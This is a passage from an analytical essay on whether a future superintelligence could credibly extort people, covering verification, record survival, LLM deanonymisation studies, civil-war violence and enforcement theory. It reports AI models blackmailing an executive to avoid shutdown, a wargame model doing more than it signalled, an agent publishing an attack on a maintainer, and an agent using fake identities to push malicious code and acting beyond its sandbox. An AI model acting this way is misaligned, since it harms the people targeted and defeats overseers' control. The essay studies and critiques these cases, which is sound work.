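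People facing an extortion system could not check its intentions, and they would be even less able to check the verdict of an arbitrator more intelligent than the system. They might trust one that humans had built earlier for that role, which Leskelä lists as a possibility, but its builders would have no reason to let it certify threats against them. She expected that even AI systems might forbid their arbitrator to serve extortionists, since any system could become a victim.

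Trust can also pass along a chain. In Leskelä's example, A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because of their history together. A and C cannot judge each other, but B can vouch for each to the other. A might be a person, B an AI adviser she has relied on for years, and C the extortion system. She would need to know that the adviser was honest with her and understood the system well enough not to be fooled, but her years of experience are evidence only of its honesty.

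Such an adviser could harm its owner by making a threat against her credible. If it truthfully told her that the system would carry out the threat, it would be doing its job, but the system would no longer need to prove the threat itself. The adviser might serve her better by refusing to examine threats at all, if the system knew of this policy in advance.

This possibility weakens Leskelä's general argument that commitments to cooperate should be easier to make than commitments to harm. Two parties who want to trade will both make an effort to check each other. The target of a threat has no such motive, because an unverified threat is easier to ignore. If the target refuses to inspect the system's code, nobody will believe the system's commitment. But people can't so easily avoid noticing that a neighbour has been punished, so building a reputation would probably be easier for an extortion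 system than arranging an inspection.

### Machines simple enough to check

Leskelä made an exception for crude mechanisms, in which an agent sets up something outside itself that reacts to events in a fixed way. Her examples include armies whose mobilisation would be too expensive to reverse, companies that sink money into equipment useful for only one strategy, and the reported Soviet system for automatic retaliation. Others can assess such a commitment by understanding the mechanism, without any insight into the agent's thinking.

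An automatic device is the commitment that humans could verify most easily. Engineers could examine a bomb under a city, for example, and confirm that it will go off on 1 May unless a payment arrives. The threat may also be more persuasive simply because no thinking agent decides whether to carry it out. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could gain credibility because they left humans with less control.

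The engineers would still have to be sure that the superintelligence could not disarm the bomb in some way they had not thought of. Leskelä observed that using a simple device does not remove the intelligent agent's influence, since the agent chose the surroundings in which the device operates. The more capable the system is, the less assurance the engineers would get from inspecting the device.

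Simplicity also makes the promise to spare those who comply harder to trust. A timer can detect whether a payment arrived, but not whether a researcher worked as hard as she could on the system's successor, or whether someone who contributed nothing had nothing to give. A device that could judge such things would need much of the system's intelligence, and people would be no better able to check it than the system. Automatic punishment therefore suits demands that a machine can measure. It becomes less trustworthy as the demand becomes vaguer, which is a problem for a demand as vague as "Help to build me."

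A device's makers may also misjudge the circumstances in which it will act. The automatic contract would punish a woman who couldn't pay because her bank had failed on 30 April as promptly as one who had refused to pay. Such errors also raise p₀.

A principal avoids some of this rigidity by handing the punishment to a more willing agent, as Schelling's extortionists do. Leskelä, citing work by Oesterheld and Conitzer, notes that people must first believe the agent's incentives really do differ from the principal's. If the agent is an AI as complex as its principal, its incentives are no easier to judge. The principal could train a narrow agent for a single bargain while the other side watches, but enforcing the outcome in the real world would probably require a more generally capable system.

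### Threats between language models

Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, tested how current AI systems handle threats when each keeps a record of what the other said and did. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers fighting over territory. Each pair met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

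On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal of what it would do and an actual move, which could differ. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, on a ladder adapted from Herman Kahn's. The models saw the options described in words, but Payne scored the aggressive ones up to 1,000 and counted a signal as matching the move if the two were within 50 points of each other. Both sides moved at the same time. Each could see its opponent's signals and moves from the previous five turns, and serious deceptions remained visible for longer.

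| Model | Move matched signal | Did more than it signalled | Did less than it signalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

A model that does less than it announces weakens its future threats, and one that does more weakens its promises of restraint, which an extortion system needs just as much. Claude's record shows how a model's threats can stay credible while its promises of restraint do not. Its moves that scored below 200 matched its signals 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, 70% of its moves went further than it had announced, and above 500, 60% did. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust when little is at stake and exploiting it when the stakes are high. Leskelä feared that any long record of honesty could serve this purpose. Sorting turns by the score of Claude's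 move exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because a turn on which Claude threatened a great deal and did little counts as a low one.

In one game GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, though it sometimes signalled much more severe action than it took. On the next-to-last turn it signalled and chose a large nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident then turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, based on GPT-5.2's record. GPT-5.2 changed in this way whenever a scenario had a deadline. It won none of its games against the other models when there was no deadline and 75% when there was one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one.

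A last-minute attack in these games could win territory, and territory decided the result, so such an attack was closer to TomR's removal of an obstacle than to a punishment. The attacks therefore need not contradict Selten's argument, which implies that threats should lose their force as the last encounter approaches. The games do not show whether a model would carry out a threat on the final turn if doing so gained it nothing.

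Threats seldom worked. The opponent backed down after 25% of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which included attacks as well as threats, and after 18% of the moves that involved tactical nuclear use or worse. The few successes came from players that had already shown they would follow through, as the reputation model would suggest. But even credible threats did not always make the opponent back down. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other highly credible, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other's signals about as credible and played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing.

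No model chose any of the eight concession options in any game. Payne wonders whether their training discourages giving in, or whether they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. He had also told some of them that they led declining powers or had an opportunity that might not come again, either of which would give any player a reason not to yield. The rules also gave them no safe way to concede, because a player that gave up territory came closer to losing and nothing obliged its opponent to stop there.

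## Finding out who failed to comply

An extortion system with every reason to carry out its threats would still have to work out whom to punish. It can watch how people respond to a current demand, but to learn what they did before it existed, it has to rely on records that people kept for other purposes.

### What would count as helping

Suppose a nurse gave no money to AI research in 2025. Before a system in 2045 could call this a refusal, it would have to decide what help it had wanted, then find out whether she knew of the demand, whether she could have met it, and whether she helped in some way her bank statements don't show.

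Almost nobody met the strict standard in Roko's post, which was to give all of one's disposable income. Under a loose standard, nearly everyone would have complied. The nurse may have paid for a chatbot subscription, helped fund a university laboratory through her taxes, written forum posts that an early model learned from, or treated an engineer who then went back to work. Even with a perfect record of all this, the system would have to estimate how much later it would have arrived without her, because records contain only what happened.

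Some contributions could count as either helping or hindering the project. A researcher who campaigned against it might have delayed it by a year, or her criticism might have led the developers to fix a fault that would have ended the project.

The system could choose any definition of compliance in 2045, but a definition could have influenced people in 2025 only if they could have guessed it then. A donor who guessed wrong would have given money to avoid punishment but would still count as a refuser.

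The system would find it harder to establish that someone knew of the demand than that she made a payment. A browsing log might show that the nurse opened a page about the basilisk, but not that she read it or took it seriously, and no log would record what a friend told her in a pub. If the system excused ignorance, people could protect themselves by claiming never to have heard of the demand, but if it didn't, it would have to punish most of humanity. It would also be hard to tell whether the nurse had been able to comply, since a bank record might show $40,000 in savings but not that she had promised the money to her brother.

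Refusing also leaves very little evidence. A bank statement that shows no donation looks the same whether the account holder decided against giving, never heard of the project, or gave cash.

### Making people prove that they helped

The system could avoid this last difficulty by punishing everyone who cannot prove that they helped, because it would then need no evidence of refusal. Helpers would have a reason to keep records of their help, and refusers would have no such records unless they forged them.

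Tracking compliance could work well when a superintelligence demands future conduct that is easy to measure. For example, if it demands $1,000 from each person, it can define exactly what counts as payment, give every payer a numbered receipt and keep its own copy.

Nobody issued receipts for past conduct. A donor in 2025 would have to guess what proof a machine might accept twenty years later, and keep it safe and legible until then. That effort adds to c, the burden of complying. People who helped without thinking of the threat, including most of the engineers, might have kept no proof. The system would also have to punish billions of people who had no proof, most of whom had never heard of the demand.

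### Which traces survive

Payments leave some of the clearest evidence, because both banks and the recipient record them. But the law requires companies to keep many records for only a few years. In the United States, banks generally have to keep transaction records for five years and employers payroll records for three. Many keep them longer, but a system looking back from 2045 could not count on finding a donation made in 2025. Cash may leave no record, and a payment to a charity doesn't show what the charity did with the money.

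Employment leaves evidence in more places, such as tax files, professional profiles and colleagues' memories. This evidence shows where someone worked, but not how well or for what purpose. A laboratory's payroll includes its cleaners, and might include an engineer who stayed to slow the project down.

Messages come closest to recording a refusal, since someone may write "I got your appeal and I'm not giving them a penny," but most people who ignore an appeal never write to anybody about it. An email usually exists in at least two accounts, so deleting one copy leaves another. Messages that only the two phones can decrypt may disappear when both people delete them or lose their phones.

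Location records are easy to connect to a person even without a name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by de Montjoye and colleagues that four points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone data. But the records don't show why someone was there. A phone that was at a laboratory for an afternoon could have belonged to an investor, a protester or someone repairing the lifts.

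Public writing is often the record that lasts longest, because strangers copy it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, note that deleting writing from the web does not remove what existing language models have learned from it. A later system could question those models if somebody had preserved them, though what a model has learned about someone's style is not a copy of everything she wrote.

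A superintelligence could infer much more from these scraps than a human detective could. It might infer a donation from a gap in someone's savings and a thank-you note in a charity's newsletter. But if two different pasts leave the same evidence, it can only estimate how likely each one is, however well it reasons. The smoke from a burnt letter still depends very slightly on what was written in it, but in practice the smoke has mixed with the atmosphere, and the light from the fire has left the Earth too fast for any machine to catch. If the only surviving evidence about a nurse is that 30% of nurses her age had heard of the demand, the system can put the chance that she had heard of it at 30% and no higher.

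### Putting names to anonymous writing

A pseudonym might not protect someone who criticised the project online. Research published in 2026 suggests that pseudonyms already offer only weak protection.

Lermen and colleagues first took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web access then named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for almost all the rest. Its recall, the share of identifiable people it named correctly, was 67%, and its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

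In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. At 99% precision, they found 45.1% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for an older method that did not use language models. They also split each Reddit user's history into two parts at least a year apart and tried to pair the parts among 10,000 candidates. At the same precision, they succeeded for about a third of the users.

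People become harder to identify as the number of candidates grows, but only slowly. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000, and Lermen and colleagues project about 27% with 100 million. They warn that their figures may overstate how many people such methods would find in practice, since someone who has publicly linked two accounts probably wasn't trying hard to stay hidden. People who say little are also much harder to match. Among Reddit users who discussed films, recall was 48.1% for those who had mentioned at least ten of the same films in both halves of their history, but 3.1% for those who had mentioned only one film in both.

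Other studies found similar gains. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested AI agents on film ratings that Netflix had once released without names. With the least information per person, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older method. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested whether models and human researchers could pick out who wrote anonymous scientific papers. The models' first guess was right 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the researchers.

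Results for private chatbot conversations vary more. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports that an attacker could link at least one anonymous conversation to its author for 50% to 75% of users in one dataset and about 10% in another. These rates came from a setting that accepted 10% of false matches, which is far too many for a system meant to spare the innocent.

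Desai and colleagues gave their models even less information, only a single text with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, a language model from Anthropic, named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 unpublished reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. It also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. That figure was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, and 2% for those who had not posted there at all.

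The researchers then varied how much reasoning the model did before answering. For accounts it knew a little about, raising the setting from lowest to highest increased its accuracy from 8% to 38%. For accounts it did not know, accuracy rose only from 0% to 8%. A superintelligence would reason far better than this model, but it would have the same difficulty with people who had left no evidence for it to use.

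A system that relied on writing as evidence could also go wrong in two other ways. Models named the author of only 1% to 4% of scientific reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-generated, so people who let an AI write for them are much harder to identify. Models can also imitate people whose writing they know. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote comments in the style of Reddit users, and for 45% of the accounts it both knew well and could identify from real comments, it attributed at least one of its own forgeries to the person it had imitated. A malicious neighbour could use such a model to make a helper look like an opponent.

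All this research identifies people who wrote something. It would help a system find outspoken critics, but a person who quietly kept her money may have written nothing about it, even under a pseudonym.

### What mistakes do to the threat

In the compliance condition, p₁ − p₀ is the share of the harm that a person can expect to avoid by complying, if somebody builds the system. The table gives this share for several error rates. The last column assumes, as in the original example, a 1 in 100 chance that somebody builds the system and a punishment as bad as losing $10 million.

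| Refusers it punishes (p₁) | Helpers it punishes by mistake (p₀) | Share of the harm avoided | Most that complying is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.85 | $85,000 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.40 | $40,000 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.45 | $45,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | $0 |

Punishing another 10% of helpers by mistake weakens the threat as much as letting another 10% of refusers escape. If a system with poor records responded by punishing more people, this would strengthen the threat only if the extra punishments fell on a larger share of refusers than of helpers.

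The figure of 0.85 also depends on the system accepting a person's help as compliance and on some trace of that help surviving. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that the system will accept her gift as compliance, and a 40% chance that it will still have evidence about people like her. If it doesn't accept the gift, it treats her as a refuser. If the evidence has gone, it must either spare everybody like her or punish them all. In both cases, giving doesn't change how the system treats her. The share falls to 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.17, and complying is worth $17,000. The person in the original example, who would lose $30,000 by complying, should now refuse.

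Even when error rates look low, most of the people punished can be innocent. For example, if 1,000 people know of the demand and nearly all of them help, a system that punishes 90% of refusers and 5% of helpers could punish more helpers than refusers.

| Refusers among the 1,000 | Refusers it punishes | Helpers it punishes | Helpers as a share of its victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |
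| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |

As more people obey, a larger share of those punished are innocent. In the last row, 49 of the 67 victims had obeyed. Helping is still much safer than refusing, since the chance of punishment is 5% for a helper and 90% for a refuser. But onlookers who see only the victims might conclude that obeying doesn't protect people, which would defeat the purpose of punishing people to build a reputation.

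The system could demand stronger evidence before it punished anyone. If it then caught half of the 20 refusers and wrongly punished one helper in 1,000, it would punish about 11 people, one of whom had helped. Complying would then avoid only about 0.50 of the harm, down from 0.85. Lermen and colleagues found a much steeper trade-off in a harder case. When only one account in 10,000 had a match to find, their method found only about 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

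### Informers and suspects in civil wars

Armies and rebel groups face a similar problem when they try to punish civilians who help the enemy. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas calls violence selective if it targets people for their own actions, and indiscriminate if it targets them for belonging to a group, such as the residents of a village. Selective violence requires information, and civilians hold most of it.

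Whether civilians tell an armed group who is helping the other side depends on who controls the area. A group in full control can register the inhabitants and watch them, so few people dare to help the other side and the group has little reason to kill. Where the group has almost no control, nobody will risk informing for it. Kalyvas therefore expected selective violence to be most common where a group is dominant but not completely secure, and indiscriminate violence to be most common where its control is weakest.

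Kalyvas tested the theory village by village in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, using interviews, court archives and other sources on the Greek Civil War. According to the chapter *Empirics II*, the results broadly support the theory. Some villages had less violence than it predicted, perhaps because neighbours who had protected each other before kept doing so. Others had more, which he attributes partly to revenge.

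Kalyvas and Kocher (2009), in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, ran a larger test using the American military's assessments of South Vietnamese hamlets. According to the summary in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2012), the Vietcong carried out selective killings much more often in hamlets they mostly controlled than in those they controlled fully or were still fighting over. American and South Vietnamese forces could not pick out individuals in hamlets under complete Vietcong control, and they bombed and shelled those hamlets most heavily.

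Later studies found exceptions to the link between control and information. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, paramilitaries selected individual victims even in neighbourhoods that rebels largely controlled, because guerrilla defectors gave them names. Research on the West Bank and Gaza found that Israel could also be selective in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled, and attributed this to Israel's much greater power. Kalyvas accepts that an actor with overwhelming resources can get information without willing local informers.

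A superintelligence might be that kind of actor, which would make the parallel weaker for future conduct. It could monitor people directly, or threaten a company's whole staff unless they named whoever had refused. Another study of Vietnam suggests that the second method can work, since communities that gave the government more information suffered more selective violence but less indiscriminate violence. But such a threat would also give the staff a reason to name somebody, even someone innocent. For past conduct, the system resembles an army entering a region twenty years after the people it is looking for were active. It could question survivors, but they might have forgotten, or might accuse people they had grudges against.

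Even an army with a list of individual suspects can punish the wrong people. The Phoenix Program, run by the United States and South Vietnam, recorded the names, aliases and birthplaces of suspected secret Vietcong agents, with photographs and fingerprints when available. It listed 73,697 people, of whom 15,438 had been killed by the end of the war. *How Free Is Free Riding in Civil Wars* (2007) estimates from the program's database that it was "wildly inaccurate", harming many civilians for every real Vietcong member. The estimate is indirect, because nobody knows for certain who on the list was guilty.

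Part of the explanation is that guilty people take precautions. Real agents had safe houses, escape routes and warnings of raids, while innocent people saw no need to hide. The same article quotes a Greek villager who recalled that German soldiers raided his village one evening and caught only men with no ties to the partisans, because the others had left to sleep outside the village.

The same pattern could reverse an extortion threat, making it more dangerous to help than to refuse. Suppose the system's records lead it to suspect 20% of helpers, wrongly, and 60% of refusers, rightly. If three out of four suspected refusers have hidden or destroyed the evidence it needs to act, it punishes 15% of refusers. If the helpers took no precautions and it punishes every helper it suspects, it punishes 20% of them. A superintelligence might see through most attempts at concealment, but not if the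 evidence no longer existed.

A system with poor records might punish whole groups instead of judging individuals, for example everyone who had lived in a country that banned its construction. *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* argues that armed groups resort to indiscriminate violence because it takes far fewer resources than selective violence, especially when they are far stronger than their opponents but lack information. If the system punishes a whole group, p₁ equals p₀ for its members, so none of them gains by complying.

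Such violence can also drive people to the other side. In occupied France, many men joined the Resistance only after the Germans began conscripting workers for their factories. In El Salvador, a significant number of women joined the guerrillas mainly to survive the army's scorched-earth campaign. However, *Killing Civilians in Civil War* notes that although many studies find that indiscriminate violence harms those who use it, a smaller number find that it benefits them.

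The effect of punishing people by group depends heavily on whether the other side can protect them. When rebels were too weak to do so, civilians in Guatemala and Chechnya sided with the government that was attacking them, and civilians in Darfur fled. An extortion system that punished people by group would therefore risk strengthening its opponents as long as a government or a rival AI could shelter its victims.

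## The means of carrying out a punishment

An electricity company can credibly threaten to cut off a customer who hasn't paid. She values her heating, and the company will still control the supply when the bill falls due. It can cut off her flat without cutting off her neighbours, and leave her power on if she pays.

For each person it threatened, an extortion system would similarly need access to something she values, and would have to keep that access until after she had refused. It would have to be able to target her individually, since blacking out a whole city would hurt people who helped as much as people who refused. It would also have to be able to withhold the harm, so it could not threaten to empty a bank account it had already emptied.

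A system that punished people in 2045 for what they did in 2025 would have no deadline, so it could spend years acquiring the means. But some of its targets would have died by then.

Other people might also block the punishment. In an earlier example, a system that punished 90% of refusers and 5% of helpers made complying worth up to $85,000. If banks, police and bystanders stopped two out of three of its punishments, including the mistaken ones, complying would be worth about $28,000. The person who would lose $30,000 by complying should then refuse.

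### Five channels of harm

| Channel | What the system must control | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging information | A secret or a believable lie, and somewhere to publish it | Website owners, people who check the claim, the target herself |
| Money and accounts | Her account, or the company that runs it | Banks, payment companies, courts |
| Hired or persuaded people | Money to pay them, or their trust | The people themselves, hiring platforms, police |
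| Institutions that already hold force | The officials who give orders, or the records they rely on | Judges, senior officers, staff who refuse |
| Machines | Equipment near her, with its power, repairs and communications | Owners, engineers, armed forces |

A system can easily withhold a secret until a deadline, but once it publishes the secret, it can no longer threaten to do so. The target can also reveal the secret first, and if she complies, she has no way to check that the system has deleted its copies. The system could threaten to publish lies about people who have no secrets, but if it published lies about thousands of people, readers would probably start to doubt all of the claims.

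Freezing someone's bank account suits a threat better, because the system can unfreeze it when she complies. However, a bank balance has value only while other people honour it. Staff who discovered the interference could restore the balance from backups, and a system that wrecked the banks to prevent this would hurt everyone at once.

AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can already hire people. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes how an agent can hire someone for a physical job through an online labour platform if a user has supplied a credit card or login. The platform RentAHuman exists for this purpose. One job advertised there was to meet a man at the door of a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

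Krook is concerned that workers hired for an errand might not know it was part of a crime. Such workers could deliver a parcel or photograph a house. Openly violent acts would need someone willing to commit them, and anyone asked could refuse or call the police.

A chatbot can also encourage someone who is already willing. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot, made with the app Replika, that he planned to kill the Queen, and it answered, "That's very wise." Police arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. But the plan was Chail's own, so the case is weak evidence that an AI could recruit an assassin.

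Police forces, courts and similar institutions already have the powers an extortion system would need. They can find one person in a city, hold her for years and release her within an afternoon. To use these institutions, the system would have to deceive the people in charge or have power over them. Arresting and imprisoning someone takes the cooperation of many people, any of whom might notice a false record or refuse an order. These checks would be much weaker if the government supported the system.

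Using machines to carry out a punishment would require less human cooperation at the time, but people currently supply the machines' electricity and spare parts. A system that ran its own factories and power stations would not need those people, and perhaps nobody could stop it. But by then it would have little use for human help, and getting that help was its reason to build a reputation for punishing. It might also find it easier to take what it wanted than to threaten anyone.

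### The 2025 blackmail experiments

In a set of experiments called "Agentic Misalignment", Anthropic tested whether models would use damaging information. Claude handled email for a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut Claude down that day. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces passages in which Anthropic describes how Claude then threatened to reveal the affair to the executive's wife and superiors.

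Anthropic ran the same test on other companies' models. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour outside tests.

The researchers did not tell the models to blackmail anyone, but they supplied most of what a threat needs: the secret, the deadline, the emails and a way to send messages. The rates measure how these models behaved when blackmail was an obvious way to avoid being shut down, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would look for such an opportunity. Developers have since replaced all five models.

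The experiments also measured only whether models made threats, not whether they carried them out. If the executive had ignored the message and switched the model off at once, it could not have sent anything to his wife. Exposing him beforehand would have removed its only leverage over him, so the model could have controlled him only while he delayed the shutdown.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

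In February 2026 an AI agent attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted a small change to make the library faster, and Shambaugh had rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that the agent had attempted a task the maintainers had set aside for beginners. The agent's post attacking him was about 1,100 words long. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. The post did not get the agent's code accepted, and the maintainers later decided that the improvement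 was too fragile to be worth having.

Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He had already removed his personal details from the databases of companies that sell them, and he recognised that an AI had written the post, so he did not fear a visit from an obsessive stranger. He also had hours free that day to draft a reply. The post might have done much more damage to someone who took a week to find out about it.

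The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work through its own online accounts. Its operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. According to the statement Shambaugh published, the operator had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and mostly sent it replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

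A file describing the agent's personality called it a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI. The post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity. The length of that stretch suggests that software was doing the work, but it does not rule out an instruction to retaliate. Nobody has verified the operator's account.

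Shambaugh received no threat before he rejected the code. The agent did the harm straight away, so it had nothing left to withhold if he changed his mind. It later published an apology, but the attack stayed online. A volunteer who has read about the episode may still hesitate before rejecting another agent's work. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a similar case, in which an agent wrote several angry posts about the editors who had banned it.

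### Fake identities in a government test

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a more persistent attempt to pressure a maintainer. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

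In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files and messages to other people, and left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

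AISI had given the agent a challenge to solve and access to the internet, and the agent ran on a version of the model without the developer's filters against cyber misuse. Nobody told it to deceive people or specifically told it not to. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. This doesn't fully explain what happened, because in some other runs an agent broke the rules even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison, leaves open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

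The agent had no lasting control over anyone. Some of the activity had gone on for days, but AISI's security team stopped every run within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic.

The three cases make it plausible that an AI could choose a person and go after something she values without detailed instructions. They are much weaker evidence of what a superintelligence would do. None of the agents carried out a threat after a refusal or kept a promise to spare someone who gave in. All were reacting to a current obstacle, such as a shutdown or rejected code, and the people concerned could still have changed their minds. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at hurting people, but it would also be better at judging whether hurting them achieved anything.

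### Holding many people in check with few punishments

Even a powerful system might be unable to punish everyone who refused. Governments have the same problem when they have too few police officers and prison cells for the number of offenders. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005), a report on crime control, explains that the more people break a law, the smaller each one's risk of punishment becomes, which leads still more people to break it.

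In *The dynamics of deterrence*, Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) argue that an authority can reverse this by concentrating its punishments, especially if it warns people first. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, Kleiman (2009) illustrates the idea with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, and the penalty for breaking it is $15. The authority can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, it picks one at random, so each expects to lose $7.50.

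| | Bob obeys | Bob breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Al obeys | Al loses $10, Bob loses $10 | Al loses $10, Bob loses $15 |
| Al breaks the rule | Al loses $15, Bob loses $10 | Each expects to lose $7.50 |

Al chooses first. If he breaks the rule, Bob will too, because $7.50 is less than $10. Al can foresee this, so he breaks the rule, and the authority punishes one of them every round.

Now suppose the authority announces that if both break the rule, it will punish Al. Al would lose $15 by breaking it whatever Bob did, so he obeys. If Bob then broke the rule, he would be the only offender and certain to be punished, so he obeys as well. The authority now controls both men with the same capacity as before, and it no longer has to punish anyone.

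In theory, a public order of priority for punishment can cover any number of people. Nobody wants to be the highest-ranked person who refuses, so nobody refuses. If 1,000 people all refused and the authority instead punished one at random, each would expect to lose only 1.5 cents. An authority can also start with a small group, bring it under control, and then use the freed capacity on the next group.

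Random punishment can work. *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (2021) compares random tax audits with audits in a publicly known order, and finds that random audits can lead to several stable outcomes, including some in which the government collects a lot of tax. Random punishment can also lead to several stable outcomes for Al and Bob if they choose at the same time, including one in which both obey because each expects the other to. A publicly known order removes the need to rely on such expectations.

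Kleiman cites a probation programme called HOPE and a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point as evidence that the principle can work in practice. In programmes of this kind, officials directly warn the people they want to deter.

### A system with wide but incomplete reach

An extortion system could use the same method to threaten far more people than it could punish. It would need to publish a ranked list of them, punish the highest-ranked person who refused, and be able to reach any person on it.

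The method is vulnerable to people who refuse regardless of the consequences. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of doing so, perhaps out of principle, and the stakes are the same as for Al and Bob. If the system can punish only one person, someone far down the list is at risk only if everybody above her obeys. Obeying is better for her only if the chance of that is above two in three. Someone with 40 people above her puts the chance at about 66.9% and obeys, but it falls below two in three for the next person, so she and everyone below her refuse.

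| People the system can punish | People it can hold in check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41 |
| 10 | About 840 |
| 100 | About 9,500 |

A harsher penalty helps most when the system can punish very few people. If the penalty were $1,000 instead of $15, the system could deter 459 people with a single punishment. But in a very large population, it would need roughly one punishment for each person who refused despite the threat. If 1% of eight billion people refused, the system would need about 80 million punishments and would have to carry out most of them.

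Its opponents could also use the list to decide whom to protect first. If guards gave the person at the top of the list an even chance of escaping punishment, refusing would have an expected cost of $7.50, and she would refuse. Police do not usually face armed opponents trying to protect every offender, so the success of a crime programme is only limited evidence that an extortion system could succeed.

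People entirely beyond the system's reach would matter less for some demands than for others. If the system wanted a new data centre, it could threaten only the people it could reach. But if it demanded that nobody build a rival AI, a single group beyond its reach could defeat the demand by building one.

The system might also gain by acting early. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, conclude that enforcement achieves more before an illegal market has grown than afterwards. A system could likewise deter people with less effort if it punished the first few refusals before others joined in. Governments would have the same reason to act while the system had only a few ways of hurting people.

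Concentrating its threats on one person at a time would give a superintelligence almost no help in deterring past conduct. Al obeys because he has heard that he is first on the list, and his obedience frees the authority to threaten Bob. People in 2025 have no such list, and by 2045 nothing the system does can reduce the number who refused. Kleiman argued that severe punishments handed out almost at random, long after the offence, would work on perfectly rational offenders but work poorly on the many who are impulsive, short-sighted or badly informed. A punishment twenty years later, under a rule that nobody announced, would be an extreme case of such a punishment.

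Even a perfectly rational person would have little to fear unless she expected to be near the top of the list. In the earlier example of 90 victims chosen at random from eight billion people, helping was worth about a tenth of a cent. If the system could punish a million people, helping would be worth only $12.50.

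## Sparing those who comply, and how people can respond

A system that can find people and hurt them gains nothing from a threat unless it also spares those who comply. In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argues that the victim must be able to avoid the pain by giving in. A man who is sure he will die whatever he does may be terrified, but he has no decision to make. Schelling quotes the instructions Persian commanders gave their envoys to some Greek cities. The envoys were to begin by promising that the Persians would not burn the houses or temples of any city that abandoned its allies. If a city refused, they were to tell its people that they would be enslaved.

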